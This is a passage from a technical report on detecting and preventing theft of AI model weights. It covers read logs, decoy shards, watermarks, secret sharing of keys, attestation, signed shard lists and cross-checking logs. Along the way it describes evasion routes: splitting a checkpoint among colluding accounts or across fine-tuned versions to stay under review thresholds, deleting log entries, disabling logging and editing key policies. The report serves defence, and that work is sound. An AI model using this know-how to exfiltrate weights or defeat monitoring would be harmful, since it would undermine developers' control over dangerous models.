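| Tensors (single arrays of weights) | 41.6 MB | 11.1% | About 24,000 | 12 minutes |
| Small chunks | 0.085 MB | 12.1% | About 12 million | 5.3 hours |

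Hashing tensors finds nearly three times as much repeated data as hashing whole files. Hashing small chunks finds only slightly more and takes about 26 times as long, so hashing tensors looks like the best choice for a filter. However, the figures for repeated data measure how much data public models share, not what fraction of thefts a filter would catch.

Matching at any block size fails once someone has encrypted, compressed or converted the data, because every block then has a new hash. The filter can't treat data as suspicious just because it is unreadable, since encryption is routine for legitimate traffic.

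If a suspected copy turns up in readable form, the developer can compare the weights directly. Wang and colleagues count how many bits differ between corresponding weights in two models of the same shape. Fine-tuned models stay close to the original, and this comparison was 93.5% accurate at determining whether two models belonged to the same family. It is useful for investigating a model found online, but not for inspecting encrypted traffic.

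### Logging reads at the storage system

A thief who takes shards from storage has to read them before transforming them, and the storage system can record which shards an account requested and when. Read logs are therefore a stronger basis for measuring coverage than inspection of outgoing data. Compression doesn't lower coverage measured this way, because a thief who reads all 200 shards reaches 100% even if the copy that leaves is much smaller.

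The developer may first have to switch this log on. According to AWS's *Enabling CloudTrail event logging for S3 buckets and objects*, Amazon's cloud service does not log reads of stored files by default. A developer that kept the default setting would have no record of reads from which to calculate coverage.

Most reads are part of normal work, so the developer has to match them with job records. If the scheduler shows that an approved training job needed all 200 shards at 3 a.m., those reads don't count toward coverage. The developer can treat an unexplained read as a possible departure until someone accounts for it. Storage systems can also serve part of a file, so the log should record which bytes each request returned.

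A read log does not help detect theft from servers that already hold the weights in memory, because an intruder there doesn't need to read them from storage. For those servers, the developer has to rely on egress limits and on replaying the model's answers, as Rinberg and colleagues propose.

### Decoy shards

Decoys avoid the problem of separating theft from normal work because no legitimate job needs them. According to *Insight into Insiders and IT* (2018), a survey of insider threats, in 2003 researchers were already proposing decoys against insiders, including fake emails planted in mailboxes.

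If a developer adds ten decoys to the 200 real shards and the thieves can't tell them apart, the 20 accounts read 40 of the 210 files on the first day. The chance that they read at least one decoy that day is about 89%, and a single read is enough to raise an alarm. This assumes the thieves choose files at random. A thief who follows the checkpoint's shard list would skip the decoys, just as legitimate software does. To catch that thief, the developer needs an entire decoy checkpoint with its own plausible metadata.

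*WiP* (2024) reports the best result for decoys against insiders. In its experiment, students played bank employees who approved loans and could earn a larger commission by improperly referring customers to a private lender. When fake applications made up 20% of the list, the researchers detected all the misuse. For a checkpoint with 200 real shards, the same proportion would be 50 decoys. But the result may not carry over to shards, because people read loan applications and choose between them, and students in an experiment have less reason for caution than a thief inside an AI company.

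Decoys also have to look real. *PHANTOM* (2026) estimates that automated scanners would flag 39.1% of decoys made from standard templates but only 13% of those tailored to the organisation. *Agentic Cloud Decoys* (2026) reports that storage folders with plausible names attracted much more activity than obvious fakes, though this was a small, informal check. An insider who works with the real checkpoints every day would be harder to fool than an intruder or a scanner.

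Some decoy documents contain a beacon, which contacts the defender when someone opens the file. *WiP* points out that a beacon may never go off if the thief reads the file offline. For decoy shards, it is safer to trigger the alert from the read log, because that works before the file leaves. The developer has to exempt backup software and virus scanners from the alert, since they read every file they find.

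### Forensic watermarks

A forensic watermark is a hidden mark in the weights that can show where a copy came from, though it can't stop a theft in progress. Liu, Shin and Wang (2026) recall in *Plug-and-Play Multi-Licensee Robust Watermarking for Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* that the French developer Mistral blamed a leak on an employee of one of its early-access customers. If every customer's copy had contained a different mark, Mistral could have used the leaked weights to identify the customer.

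Liu and colleagues designed a system that marks each recipient's copy of a model. The owner trains a set of small weight changes once and combines them differently for each recipient, so new recipients don't require more training. In tests on five models, the team identified the right recipient up to 100% of the time from the weights and at least 98.8% of the time from the model's outputs alone. The mark also survives if several recipients average their copies, up to a group size that depends on how the owner sets up the system.

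Brown and colleagues' watermark is aimed more directly at theft from a data centre. They hide a 128-bit message in a layer of the model to record the time and the data centre or server the layer came from. Adding it takes 0.1 seconds on one Nvidia A100 chip. After further training on 1.2 million tokens, fewer than 3% of the raw bits were wrong, and error correction recovered the full message. The team tested only one layer and did not test deliberate attempts to remove the watermark.

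*PathMark* (2026) reports that its watermark still had a success rate of about 90% after 25% pruning, which deletes little-used parts of the network. But *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (Nasery, Contente and colleagues, 2025) found that ten schemes for recognising a model by its answers failed against an adversary who knew how they worked, eight of them in every test. The study did not cover marks that an owner reads from the weights. Until independent researchers have tested those marks as harshly, a developer should treat a recovered mark as good evidence but draw no conclusion from a missing one.

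A watermark helps with a split theft only if the developer marks each stored copy differently. A model assembled from several copies would then contain several marks, which could help identify the servers involved. If all 20 accounts read from the same copy, the mark identifies that copy but not the accounts. Different marks also produce different hashes, so 20 marked copies of the checkpoint could require up to 4,000 hashes instead of 200.

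### A graph of shards, accounts and devices

The read and transfer logs together contain enough information to build a graph whose nodes are shards, accounts, devices and destinations. If account 7 uses laptop 12 to send shards 31 and 32 to an outside address, the graph links those five nodes.

An analyst can use this graph to check whether a group has divided a checkpoint among its members. The analyst needs the group's coverage and the share of its shard copies that are distinct, meaning that they don't repeat a shard another member already took:

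| Group | Shard copies | Coverage | Share distinct |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 20 thieves, ten shards each | 200 | 100% | 100% |
| 20 accounts that each pick ten shards at random | 200 | About 64% | About 64% |
| 20 researchers who each copy the whole checkpoint | 4,000 | 100% | 5% |
| One training job that loads the shards onto 20 machines | 200 | 100% | 100% |

Thieves who divide the work don't repeat each other's downloads, unlike colleagues who need the same model. The training job is legitimate but produces the same numbers as the theft, because a large model may not fit on one machine and each machine loads only its own part. The analyst can tell the job from the theft because a single service account started it, the scheduler has a record of it, and all 20 machines are approved.

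Checking every possible group of accounts would take far too long, because 300 accounts can form about 7.5 × 10^30 groups of 20. It is more practical to start with a checkpoint that has unexplained reads and look for links among the accounts that made them, such as a shared destination, a shared device or similar login times.

The fan-in, in which many accounts send to one, is the most useful of the patterns banks look for when detecting weight theft. The fan-out, in which one account sends to many, is much less informative because every researcher takes shards from the same storage system. GARG-AML, which scores accounts by how closely their network resembles smurfing, would therefore have to leave that system out of the graph.

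Banks also look for accounts that pass on almost everything they receive. That test doesn't apply directly to shards, because someone who forwards a shard can keep a copy. But the developer can match files by hash, whereas a bank can only compare amounts. If an unaltered shard arrives on a laptop and later leaves it, the matching hash proves that it is the same file.

Shared accounts make the graph less informative. If 20 people use one service account, they appear as a single node, and their reads are hard to separate from backups that run under the same account. The developer can fix much of this by giving every job and AI agent its own short-lived credentials, tied to the person who started it. The graph would then show which job read each shard, though an attacker who hijacked a job could still hide some reads among those the job legitimately needs.

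Cloud providers may hold the missing part of the graph, so the developer has to calculate coverage from all their logs together. For this, the providers only need to share shard names, times, and account and destination identifiers. Combining logs can be awkward even within one provider. AWS's *Amazon S3 CloudTrail events* describes special cases for requests that involve more than one cloud account, so a developer should run test reads and confirm that they appear where its analysts will look. Customer logs may also leave out access by the provider's own staff below the storage service, the kind of threat Habryka raised.

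### How well the methods handle each kind of split

Splitting across devices is the easiest kind to counter, because coverage doesn't depend on which machine a shard leaves from, and an egress limit at the boundary applies to all machines together. Splitting across dates is also weak against coverage, because the count never resets. Splitting across dates works better when the log can't identify the shards, such as when an intruder hides weights in a model's answers.

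Splitting the weights across several people is the hardest case to deal with. Coverage would show that a checkpoint was leaving, but the developer would still have to identify who was responsible. The graph may have gaps where thieves use shared accounts or several providers.

| Split across | Judgement | What has been tested | What is inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Detectable if logs name the account and shard; culprits may be hard to identify | Tian and colleagues' search for groups in real payments; decoys in a student experiment | That group searches and decoys work for shards |
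| Devices | Easiest to counter | The speed of hashing, on public models | That meters and read logs hold up against a skilled intruder |
| Dates | Easy to counter with permanent coverage; hard if shards can't be identified | The e-process, on simulated leaks through answers | That sequential tests work as well on staff transfers |

The arithmetic of coverage and egress limits is certain, but it depends on complete logs, accurate meters and a correct register of approved systems. A security team can test all three with the same authorised transfers it uses to measure reviewers' attention. To do this, the team splits a worthless checkpoint, the same size as the real one, among several people, machines and weeks, and records how much has left when the first alarm goes off.

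## Applying these methods to encryption keys

Shard coverage matters less if the shards are encrypted, because a thief who has all 200 still needs the key to read them. Encryption moves much of the problem from the weights to the key. *Tessera* (2026) describes a design for chips that run models outside data centres, in which the developer generates a random 256-bit key for each model and encrypts the weights with it.

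Such a key is only 32 bytes, far too small for any size threshold to catch. The draft rule's 10 GB threshold is enough for about 300 million keys, and the log entry for a transfer would probably be larger than the key. Egress limits fail for the same reason. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues point out that a leak too slow for weights can still carry a small secret, so a key could even leave in a model's answers.

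A developer therefore has to count each use, copy or export of a key, and each change to the list of who may use it, instead of counting bytes.

### Reading the key log with the shard log

A key is useful to a thief only with the encrypted weights, but the thief may obtain the key and the weights months apart, through different accounts. Suppose the 20 accounts in the invented case copy 200 encrypted shards from a backup in March, and another account obtains the key in October. There would be only one odd request in the key log, and an analyst reading the shard log might dismiss the copying because the people who copied the files couldn't read them at the time.

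Connecting these events requires both logs to identify the key. *Recommendation for Key Management* (Barker and Barker, 2025), a draft guideline from the US standards agency NIST, describes storing a key's identifier with the data it protects. It also requires an inventory of all long-term keys, which should give each key's owner, purpose and expiry date. If both logs include the identifier, software can show a checkpoint's coverage next to every alert about its key.

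The right response depends on what the thief already has:

| | Encrypted shards still inside | Encrypted shards have left |
|---|---|---|
| **Key safe** | Continue as normal | Re-encrypt the remaining copies with a new key, then destroy the old key |
| **Key possibly exposed** | Re-encrypt with a new key and delete every old copy | Treat the model as stolen |

Re-encryption solves the problem if the key leaks before the shards are taken, because the stolen key won't open the new files. Once the shards are gone, re-encryption alone doesn't help, because the old key still opens the thief's copy, but the developer can destroy every copy of that key before anyone steals it. Barker and Barker suggest the same technique for wiping large volumes of encrypted key material. Destroying the key works only if the developer notices the missing shards in time, so monitoring should cover encrypted shards.

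### Splitting a key into shares

A developer can avoid storing a whole key in one place by using secret sharing, which divides the key into pieces called shares. In a three-of-five scheme, five servers or people hold one share each. Anyone with three of the shares can reconstruct the key, but someone with only two learns nothing about it.

The standard method, which Adi Shamir published in 1979, hides the secret in a random curve. For a three-of-five scheme, the curve is

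f(x) = s + ax + bx² (mod q).

Here, s is the secret, a and b are random numbers, and q is a prime number larger than any possible secret. "Mod q" means keeping only the remainder after dividing by q. Server 1 receives f(1), server 2 receives f(2), and so on. The secret is f(0), which nobody receives.

For a small example, let the secret be 7, with q = 17, a = 5 and b = 1. The five shares are 13, 4, 14, 9 and 6. Servers 1, 2 and 3 can recover the secret with the formula

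s = 3f(1) − 3f(2) + f(3) = 39 − 12 + 14 = 41,

which leaves a remainder of 7 when divided by 17. A thief with only the first two shares can't rule out any secret from 0 to 16, because exactly one curve fits each of them.

A thief who steals two-thirds of a checkpoint's shards has two-thirds of the checkpoint. But if recovering a key takes three shares, the thief learns nothing about it from the first two, and then the whole key from the third. Each share is also about as long as the key, so its size doesn't help detect theft. The developer should instead count how many different shares have been exposed.

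### Renewing the shares

A patient thief could still collect three shares over several years. *Proactive Secret Sharing* (Herzberg, Jarecki and colleagues, 1995) presents a way for the servers to prevent this by regularly replacing their shares without changing the secret.

At each renewal, every server creates a random curve that equals zero at x = 0. It sends each other server one point on that curve, encrypted so that only the recipient can read it. Each server adds the values meant for it to its old share, then erases the old share and the values. Because all the added curves are zero at x = 0, the secret stays the same.

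Suppose that in the small example the five random curves add up to 4x + 2x²:

| Server | Old share | Added value (mod 17) | New share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13 | 6 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 | 16 | 3 |
| 3 | 14 | 13 | 10 |
| 4 | 9 | 14 | 6 |
| 5 | 6 | 2 | 8 |

The new shares of servers 1, 2 and 3 give 6 − 9 + 10 = 7, the correct secret. A thief who combines the old shares of servers 1 and 2 with the new share of server 3 gets 39 − 12 + 10 = 37, which leaves a remainder of 3 instead of 7, and has no way to correct the error.

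Herzberg and colleagues give the example of a secret that must last five years. Renewing the shares weekly gives a thief one week, instead of five years, to collect enough of them. If each server has an independent 1% chance of exposing its share in any week, the chance that a thief collects the three shares needed within five years is over 99% without renewal and about 0.3% with weekly renewal.

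Renewing shares therefore protects well against theft spread over time, and weights have no similar defense because a developer can't make a stolen shard obsolete. But renewal doesn't stop three people from combining their shares within the same period. A three-of-five scheme is guaranteed to be secure only if at most two servers are compromised in each period, however often the servers renew their shares.

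Requiring four of the five shares would make collusion harder, but the renewal protocol tolerates only a minority of compromised servers, so its guarantee would not hold if three of the five were compromised. The developer would also lose the key if any two shares were lost, unless it had a backup.

Renewal also depends on servers erasing their old shares and on the developer removing intruders, and the developer has to check both. The key itself doesn't change, so three shares from the same past week still reveal it, and a backup system that keeps old shares can undo the benefit of renewal. An intruder who remains on a server gets its new share every week and can take as long as needed to break into two more servers. Herzberg and colleagues assume that operators can remove a detected intruder, for example by rebooting the server.

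### Counting exposed shares

A share counts as exposed if someone other than its holder may have read it. Examples include a lost device, an unexplained login to the holder's server and a backup restored in an unexpected place.

The count normally resets to zero at renewal, but if an intruder was on a server during renewal, that server counts toward both the old and new periods. The developer should also keep a separate count for any past period whose shares still exist in a backup.

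With a three-of-five scheme, a developer could respond as follows:

| Different shares exposed in one period | Response |
|---|---|
| One | Remove any intruder, then renew the shares at once |
| Two | Also stop releasing the key until every holder has been checked |
| Three or more | Treat the key as exposed and check the coverage of its checkpoint |

Renewing the shares can't help once three from the same period are exposed, because the thief already knows the key and renewal doesn't change the key. The developer then has to re-encrypt the weights.

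The servers can also provide evidence of tampering. In the full protocol, each server publishes values that let the others check its updates, and a server that finds an error broadcasts a signed accusation. The servers also renew their signing keys. If an intruder tries to replace a server's key while the real server is renewing it, the others receive two conflicting messages with valid signatures, which Herzberg and colleagues treat as public proof that the server was compromised.

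Splitting works best for a key that people rarely need, such as the backup of a master key, because rebuilding it puts the whole key in one place. Herzberg and colleagues also mention a variant in which servers use their shares together without rebuilding the secret.

### Hardware security modules

For everyday use, a developer can keep the master key in a hardware security module (HSM), a device that stores keys and performs cryptographic operations with them. Software sends the module a request and gets back the result without needing access to the key. According to Barker and Barker, these modules have tamper-resistant cases and sensors, and they erase sensitive data if someone tries to break in.

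US certification has four levels of protection. Level 2 requires signs of tampering to be visible, level 3 requires a high probability of detecting and responding to a physical attack, and level 4 requires the module to erase its unencrypted secrets as soon as it detects that someone has penetrated the case. However, *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore et al., 2026) notes that the standard wasn't explicitly designed to stop state attackers.

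Developers can usually mark a key as non-exportable, which prevents the module from outputting it, but they shouldn't assume that every key in a module has this protection. Barker and Barker allow keys to leave a module in protected form, and modules need some way to back up keys. If a key can't leave, a thief has to use it inside the module, where each use can be logged.

Sending a terabyte of weights through a module would be impractical, so developers use envelope encryption, in which a data key encrypts the weights and a master key encrypts the data key. The module decrypts only the data key and passes it to the software that decrypts the weights. A 32-byte data key therefore leaves the module each time a job loads the model, even if the master key is non-exportable, and the developer has to control where the data key goes.

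### Approval and release to verified hardware

Anthropic already uses the two-person rule for access to weights, and Thiergart and colleagues also apply it to the keys that protect the weights. For operations on weights, at least one approver must hold the highest of the standard's five clearances. A developer can enforce the two-person rule through approval software or by splitting the key among several people. Splitting gives stronger protection because an administrator who can bypass approval software still can't use a key that doesn't exist until enough people supply their shares.

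Approval controls who can request a key but doesn't show whether the receiving machine is safe. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) describes how a key service can check the machine before releasing a key:

1. The machine starts a secure enclave, an isolated environment whose memory even the operating system can't read.
2. The hardware measures the software in the enclave and signs the result, together with a temporary public key.
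3. The key service checks the signature and compares the measurement with a list of approved software.
4. If both checks pass, the service encrypts the data key with the temporary public key, so that only the enclave can open it.

This signed proof is called attestation. NVIDIA's *Architecture Summary* describes a similar system, in which the model stays encrypted until the hardware and software pass attestation. The person who starts the job never needs to see the key.

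With such a service, a thief needs permission to use the key rather than the key itself, so the policy that grants permission becomes a target. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe an attacker who takes over a developer's cloud administrator account, finds the encrypted weights and gains access to them through "a simple policy edit". Changing a key's policy can therefore be as serious as exporting the key.

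A developer can avoid this risk by running its own key service outside the cloud account, but building a secure one is difficult. It can instead run the service inside the enclave, so that the key never leaves the enclave. According to Pattern Labs and Anthropic, RAND's two highest security levels effectively require this. For especially risky models, they also suggest keeping the key service offline until an approved job needs it. Any attempt to reach the service at other times would then stand out.

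### What to log and what looks suspicious

Barker and Barker recommend logging all access to keys, including failed attempts. They require any access to an unencrypted key to be traceable to the person, device or program responsible, but only recommend this for key shares. A developer that counts exposed shares should require it for shares too.

The draft guideline recommends reviewing highly unusual events as possible signs of attack, but leaves open which combinations to look for. The following are reasonable places to start:

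| Control | Events to log | Suspicious series |
|---|---|---|
| Secret sharing | Reads, backups and renewals of shares; accusations between servers | Unexplained reads of two shares in one period; a missed renewal followed by a read |
| Hardware security module | Key uses, exports, backups, failed requests and tamper alarms | Failed export requests from several accounts, followed by an unscheduled backup |
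| Approval by several people | Requester, approvers, reason, key and time | Two people who repeatedly approve each other's requests without matching jobs |
| Release to verified hardware | Machine, software measurement, key and result | Several failed checks, a change to the approved list, then a successful release |
| Access policy | Each change and who made it | A new permission, a key release, then removal of the permission |

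Some of these events are too common to review by hand. If 50 servers load a checkpoint for a new deployment, the service may release the checkpoint's data key 50 times in a few minutes. Software should match each release with a scheduled job and raise an alarm if a 51st release has no matching job.

Exports, policy changes and unexpected reads of shares should be much rarer. If a developer had 20 a month and spent 50 minutes on each, which is roughly how long banks spend on an alert, reviewing them all would take 200 hours a year. The detector for weight transfers in the earlier example required about 6,300 hours of review. A developer can therefore review all of these events without a statistical test to choose among them.

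The logs need protection as well, since an administrator who can change a policy may also be able to delete the record of the change. The developer should send key logs to a separate system that the key administrators can't edit.

### What encryption leaves exposed

Even perfect key protection doesn't prevent every theft, because a chip needs the decrypted weights to run the model. In principle, homomorphic encryption allows computation on data that stays encrypted, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic consider it too immature for the speed and scale that AI models require.

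Enclaves reduce this exposure, but current ones don't stop every attacker. *CloakLM* (2026) warns that someone with physical access to a chip may be able to read unencrypted weights from its memory, even if the chip supports secure enclaves. Gekker and colleagues add that the most advanced systems still rely on dozens of components, and compromising any one of them can expose the weights. None of these attacks requires a stolen key, so the key log may record only the original, legitimate release.

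Enclaves can also make an investigation harder because they are designed to keep outsiders, including the developer's own security team, from looking inside. Gekker and colleagues write that the obstacles to wider use include a lack of suitable monitoring tools, uncertainty about how to respond to incidents, and the difficulty of managing keys at scale.

Gekker and colleagues propose a secure weight module, a tamper-resistant device that would store the weights and do all the computation on them. It would work somewhat like a hardware security module (HSM), but would need to contain the equivalent of a full AI chip instead of relatively simple circuits. They expect it to take several years to be ready for production. Even then, someone could use the model's answers to train an imitation.

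Authorised users are the other large gap. If the 20 account holders in the invented case can open the checkpoint for their work, the storage system may decrypt each shard for them automatically. They would not need to steal the key, and their requests would look ordinary in the key log. Releasing keys only to approved enclaves would block this route, but researchers who need to examine or change the weights directly may not be able to work in an enclave. For them, the developer still has to rely on shard coverage and egress limits.

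### Which bank methods work for keys

Neither reporting thresholds based on amount nor the practice of adding up amounts carries over from banking to encryption keys. The repealed export rule for model weights is a better guide because it applied to any amount.

Linking people does work for keys, and it is easier than in banking or with weights. Five key-share holders can form only ten groups of three, so an analyst can check every group, which is impossible with 300 accounts. The analyst should look for anything that gives one person control of several shares, such as a common administrator, cloud account or manager. If one administrator can reset the passwords of three holders, the three-of-five scheme has a single point of failure.

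The duty to report suspicion also applies to keys, but it needs to be stricter. There should be no minimum amount, and the draft rule's 24 hours is too long because a thief can copy a key in an instant. The key service should automatically pause key releases after a serious alarm. A false alarm would cause moderate disruption, since servers that have already loaded the model can keep running but new jobs have to wait.

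A developer could add this to the draft rule as a sixth clause:

6. Report every key export, unexplained key release, exposed share and change to a key's access policy immediately, whatever the amount of data. If two shares are exposed in one period, stop releasing the key until the security team has checked every holder.

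## Using and protecting checkpoint metadata

Shard coverage is reliable only if the shard list and logs are. If an intruder deletes 50 of the 200 entries from the invented checkpoint's shard list, software will ignore copies of those 50 shards. If the intruder can also delete log entries, the count will miss whole transfers. A developer therefore needs to know when someone has altered the metadata, and also needs to keep thieves from reading it, because the metadata shows where the weights are.

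### Signed shard lists

A digital signature is a value that only the holder of a private key can compute for a file, but that anyone with the matching public key can check. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, has published a format for signing AI models called OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS). *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) explains that the signature file lists every file in the model with its hash, and that one signature covers the whole list. To verify a model, software checks the signature, recomputes each file's hash and compares the results with the list.

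The signature matters because someone who can replace a shard can often replace its recorded hash too. Nesbitt (2026) points out in *Signing is for the bad days* that a recorded hash can show that data hasn't changed since the hash was recorded, but not that it was ever the right data. If the list of hashes is signed, an intruder also needs the signing key to replace a hash without detection.

The Coalition for Secure AI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025) recommends signing a model as early as possible, because an insider could tamper with it between training and release. Early signing also helps detect theft, because a developer can measure coverage of an intermediate checkpoint as soon as its list exists. However, a signature, like a hash, doesn't show whether someone has copied the model.

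### A hash tree with four shards

A hash tree combines the hashes of many files into one value, called the root. Software hashes each shard, then repeatedly combines the hashes in pairs until only the root is left.

For a small example, let each shard's hash be a two-digit number, and combine two numbers by taking the last two digits of 3 × left + 7 × right. An unpaired number moves up to the next level unchanged.

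| | Original | Shard 3 altered | Shard 3's entry deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shard hashes | 21, 58, 43, 76 | 21, 58, 95, 76 | 21, 58, 76 |
| Next level | 69, 61 | 69, 17 | 69, 76 |
| Root | 34 | 26 | 39 |

Either change gives a different root, so a developer that has kept the original root, 34, knows something is wrong. The tree also helps find an altered shard. The left half still gives 69, so the change must be on the right, and comparing the last two hashes identifies shard 3. Someone could easily find other inputs that give 34 under this toy rule, but nobody knows how to do that with a modern hash function.

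For 200 shards, the tree has eight levels of pairing. A company that receives only shard 31 can check that the shard belongs to the checkpoint using the signed root and at most eight other hashes (256 bytes). The company doesn't need the full shard list, which the developer may prefer not to share.

### Append-only logs

The same tree can protect the transfer log. If the four numbers are the hashes of four log entries and an intruder deletes the third, the root changes from 34 to 39. But an intruder who controls the log can also replace the stored root, so someone else must keep a copy of it where the intruder can't change it.

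In an append-only log, software can add entries but can't change or remove old ones without detection. Each time the log grows, it produces a new root and a short proof that the earlier entries are all still there. Anyone who kept an earlier root can check this proof.

Sigstore, an open-source project for signing software, runs a public log of signatures. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* explains that recording each signature publicly makes it harder for a rogue insider to release a model in the company's name unnoticed. Sigstore's documentation for the OMS software, *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025), says signers should watch the log for unexpected uses of their identity.

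A developer with secret checkpoints wouldn't want to announce each one in a public log. The software also supports private installations, so the developer can keep the log internal and, every few minutes, give an auditor only the latest root, which reveals nothing about the entries.

An append-only log preserves false entries along with true ones. It also omits any transfer that nobody logged, so the developer needs several logs to compare.

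### The state of model signing

The OMS software reached version 1.0 in April 2025 and version 1.1 in October. Its own listing classed version 1.1.1 as alpha, an early stage of development. In a July episode of OpenSSF's podcast *What's in the SOSS?* (2026), project lead Mihai Maruseac said version 1.2 would come soon.

NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* says that the company has signed all its own models in its public catalogue since March 2025. Maruseac said that Kaggle, Google's site for sharing models and data, creates a signature during upload and verifies it on its own servers. OpenSSF's *2026 Q1 AI/ML WG and model signing project* (2026) names IBM and Cohere as other adopters of model signing.

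These uses mainly protect people who download models. OpenSSF's two updates do not list OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind among the users. Maruseac now works at OpenAI, but that doesn't show that OpenAI signs its checkpoints this way. A developer could use the format for secret checkpoints, because the format treats a model as a collection of files.

Version 2 is meant to put many signed statements about a model, such as its test scores and the model it came from, into one file. The first proposal puts each statement on its own line, and Maruseac acknowledged that someone could delete a line. The remaining signatures would still be valid. A signed root over all the lines, as in the four-shard example, would expose the deletion, provided the verifier knows which root is the latest.

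### Lineage records

Staff constantly rename checkpoints, fine-tune them for particular tasks, and quantize them, which means storing each weight with fewer bits. A renamed checkpoint keeps the same hashes, but fine-tuning and quantization produce files with new ones.

If the developer measures coverage separately for each version, a thief can split a theft across versions. Suppose staff have made 25 lightly fine-tuned versions of the invented checkpoint, each with 200 shards. A thief who takes a different eight shards from each version reaches 4% coverage of each, below the 5% that opens a review. The 200 stolen shards together cover the whole model. Fine-tuned versions usually stay close to the original, so the assembled model might work reasonably well.

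To prevent this, each version needs a lineage record, a signed statement of its source and any changes made to it. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends a new signature after every fine-tuning, distillation or quantization. In its suggested format, the signer claims that model X came from process P with inputs I, "as attested by identity A".

Signatures are an important part of protecting checkpoint metadata. In a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, Sharif notes that the inventory formats CycloneDX and SPDX document a model's lineage but offer no cryptographic verification. In Sharif's design, each stage's signed record refers to the previous stage's record, so an insider who wants to disconnect a copy from its source would have to forge a record or leave a visible gap.

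With these records, the developer can add up coverage across the whole family. It should count each shard by the part of the original model it contains, regardless of the shard's hash. In the 25-version theft, combined coverage would reach 5% after ten shards, or 50 GB.

Coverage calculations need to account for quantization. If the original uses 16 bits per weight and the copy uses four, the copy is 250 GB instead of 1,000 GB. One 5 GB shard of the copy contains the weights from four original shards, so it should add 2% to coverage instead of 0.5%. Under a fixed 10 GB threshold, a thief could take this copy unreported in 25 transfers instead of 100.

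This calls for another clause in the draft rule:

7. Every renamed, fine-tuned or reduced-precision copy keeps the custody rules of its source and counts toward the same totals. Only the security team can approve an exception, and it must record the reason.

A distilled model learns from the original's answers and doesn't contain its weights, so it shouldn't count toward the original's coverage. But it may have many of the same dangerous abilities, so it should keep the original's custody rules until the security team has assessed it.

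Staff may forget to create a record or avoid creating one. The storage system can catch many of these cases by flagging any large file without a signed record. If an approved job reads a whole checkpoint and writes 250 GB of new files, the job's owner should have to explain what those files are.

Lineage records also help after a theft. OpenSSF's GUAC tool builds a searchable graph from signed statements. Maruseac gives the example of using GUAC to list every model trained on a dataset that has become too old. A developer could similarly find every descendant of a stolen checkpoint and every other checkpoint that used the same key.

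### Comparing four logs

An ordinary transfer of encrypted shards leaves traces in several logs. Suppose account 7 sends shards 31 and 32 from laptop 12 to an outside address. The identity log shows a login from the laptop at 13:50. The key log shows a key released to the laptop at 14:04, the storage log shows a 10 GB read at 14:05, and the network log shows about 10 GB going out at 14:09.

If an intruder deletes the storage entry, the other three still show a key release and a large upload with no corresponding read. Software can find the gap by matching entries by device and time. It shouldn't require equal sizes, because compression could make the upload smaller than the read.

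A missing entry can also have an innocent cause:

| Log without a matching entry | Possible sign of theft | Possible innocent cause |
|---|---|---|
| Storage | The shards came from an unregistered copy, or someone deleted the entry | The machine already had the shards |
| Network | The data left by an unmetered route, such as a portable drive | The shards stayed on the machine for an approved job |
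| Identity | Someone used stolen credentials | A long job renewed its access without a new login |
| Key | An unencrypted copy exists | The machine still had the key from an earlier job |

If innocent causes leave 1% of the invented developer's 2,000 daily transfers without a match, the comparison produces 20 alerts a day, which gives reviewers about as much work as the detector discussed earlier. The developer can reduce these alerts by synchronising the clocks and giving every job an identifier that appears in all four logs.

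A case from software publishing shows how a missing record can help investigators. In December 2024, attackers compromised Ultralytics, a computer-vision software project. Nesbitt (2026), in *Signing and Attestations Across Package Registries*, recounts that the first malicious releases came through the project's normal release process and had valid signed records of their origin. The attackers then used a leaked access token to upload a later batch, which had no such records, so investigators could tell the two batches apart.

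The first batch shows that the method is limited when an attacker controls the approved process, because every log can then contain the right entry. In the hypothetical theft, all 100 transfers could appear in all four logs, and only coverage would show that something was wrong.

Comparison also fails if one administrator controls all the logs. Anyone with that administrator's account can delete the same transfer from every log, and the remaining entries will still match. Suppose an intruder has a 20% chance of gaining control of any one team's log. If one administrator runs all four logs, the intruder has a 20% chance of controlling them all, compared with 0.16% if four teams run them and the chances are independent.

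The developer should therefore give each log a different administrator and send the roots to someone outside all four teams. A small company may not have enough staff for this, but it can at least have its cloud provider keep one log and an outside auditor keep the roots, so that its own administrator can't rewrite past entries.

An administrator could also switch off logging before a transfer. To make this visible, each log can number its entries and write one every minute even when nothing happens. If a log has no new entries for five minutes, the security team should find out why before more weights leave.

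### The travel rule for payments

Once weights leave for a cloud provider or an outside evaluator, the developer's own logs no longer record what happens to them. Banks have a partial answer to this problem. The US travel rule, described in Money Laundering Bulletin's *FinCEN proposes ‘Travel Rule’ threshold cut to US$250 for international transfers*, requires the sender's details to go with the payment instructions to every institution in the chain. Both this rule and a separate one on what records each institution must keep have a $3,000 threshold.

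In October 2020, FinCEN and the Federal Reserve proposed lowering the recordkeeping threshold to $250 for transfers that start or end outside the United States. FinCEN proposed the same change to the travel rule. According to 品傳媒's *美國FinCEN與聯準會撤回加密貨幣旅行規則提案 250美元門檻喊卡* (2026), a Taiwanese news report, FinCEN's reason was that criminals were increasingly moving money in small transactions.

The agencies withdrew both proposals in November 2026, so the thresholds remain at $3,000. The agencies cited the time that had passed and changes in cryptocurrency markets and the law. EconoTimes' *FinCEN and Fed Withdraw $250 Cross-Border Transfer Proposal* (2026) reports that the agencies had received nearly 3,000 comments, many of them form letters. Some commenters warned of costs to small institutions and said the rule could push people who send money to relatives abroad toward less regulated services.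 Others argued that inflation since the $3,000 limit began in 1995 justified raising it. Coin Center, a cryptocurrency policy group, had objected that a $250 threshold would expose many ordinary people's everyday transactions to surveillance.

These objections are much weaker for weights. A developer moves weights between a few organisations that already have contracts with one another, and software can write the records. The case for including small transfers is also stronger, because a thief can split a checkpoint into small pieces and honest staff have little need to move weights without a record. A travel record for weights should therefore cover transfers of any size.

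### A record that travels with the weights

An open proposal to the OMS project already deals with part of this. In ralphbean, in *Model Transfer and Attestation Lifecycle*, signed statements follow a model from its trainer to a public hub and then to a company that uses it, with the model's root hash linking them. A custody record also has to identify who is responsible and what the recipient may do:

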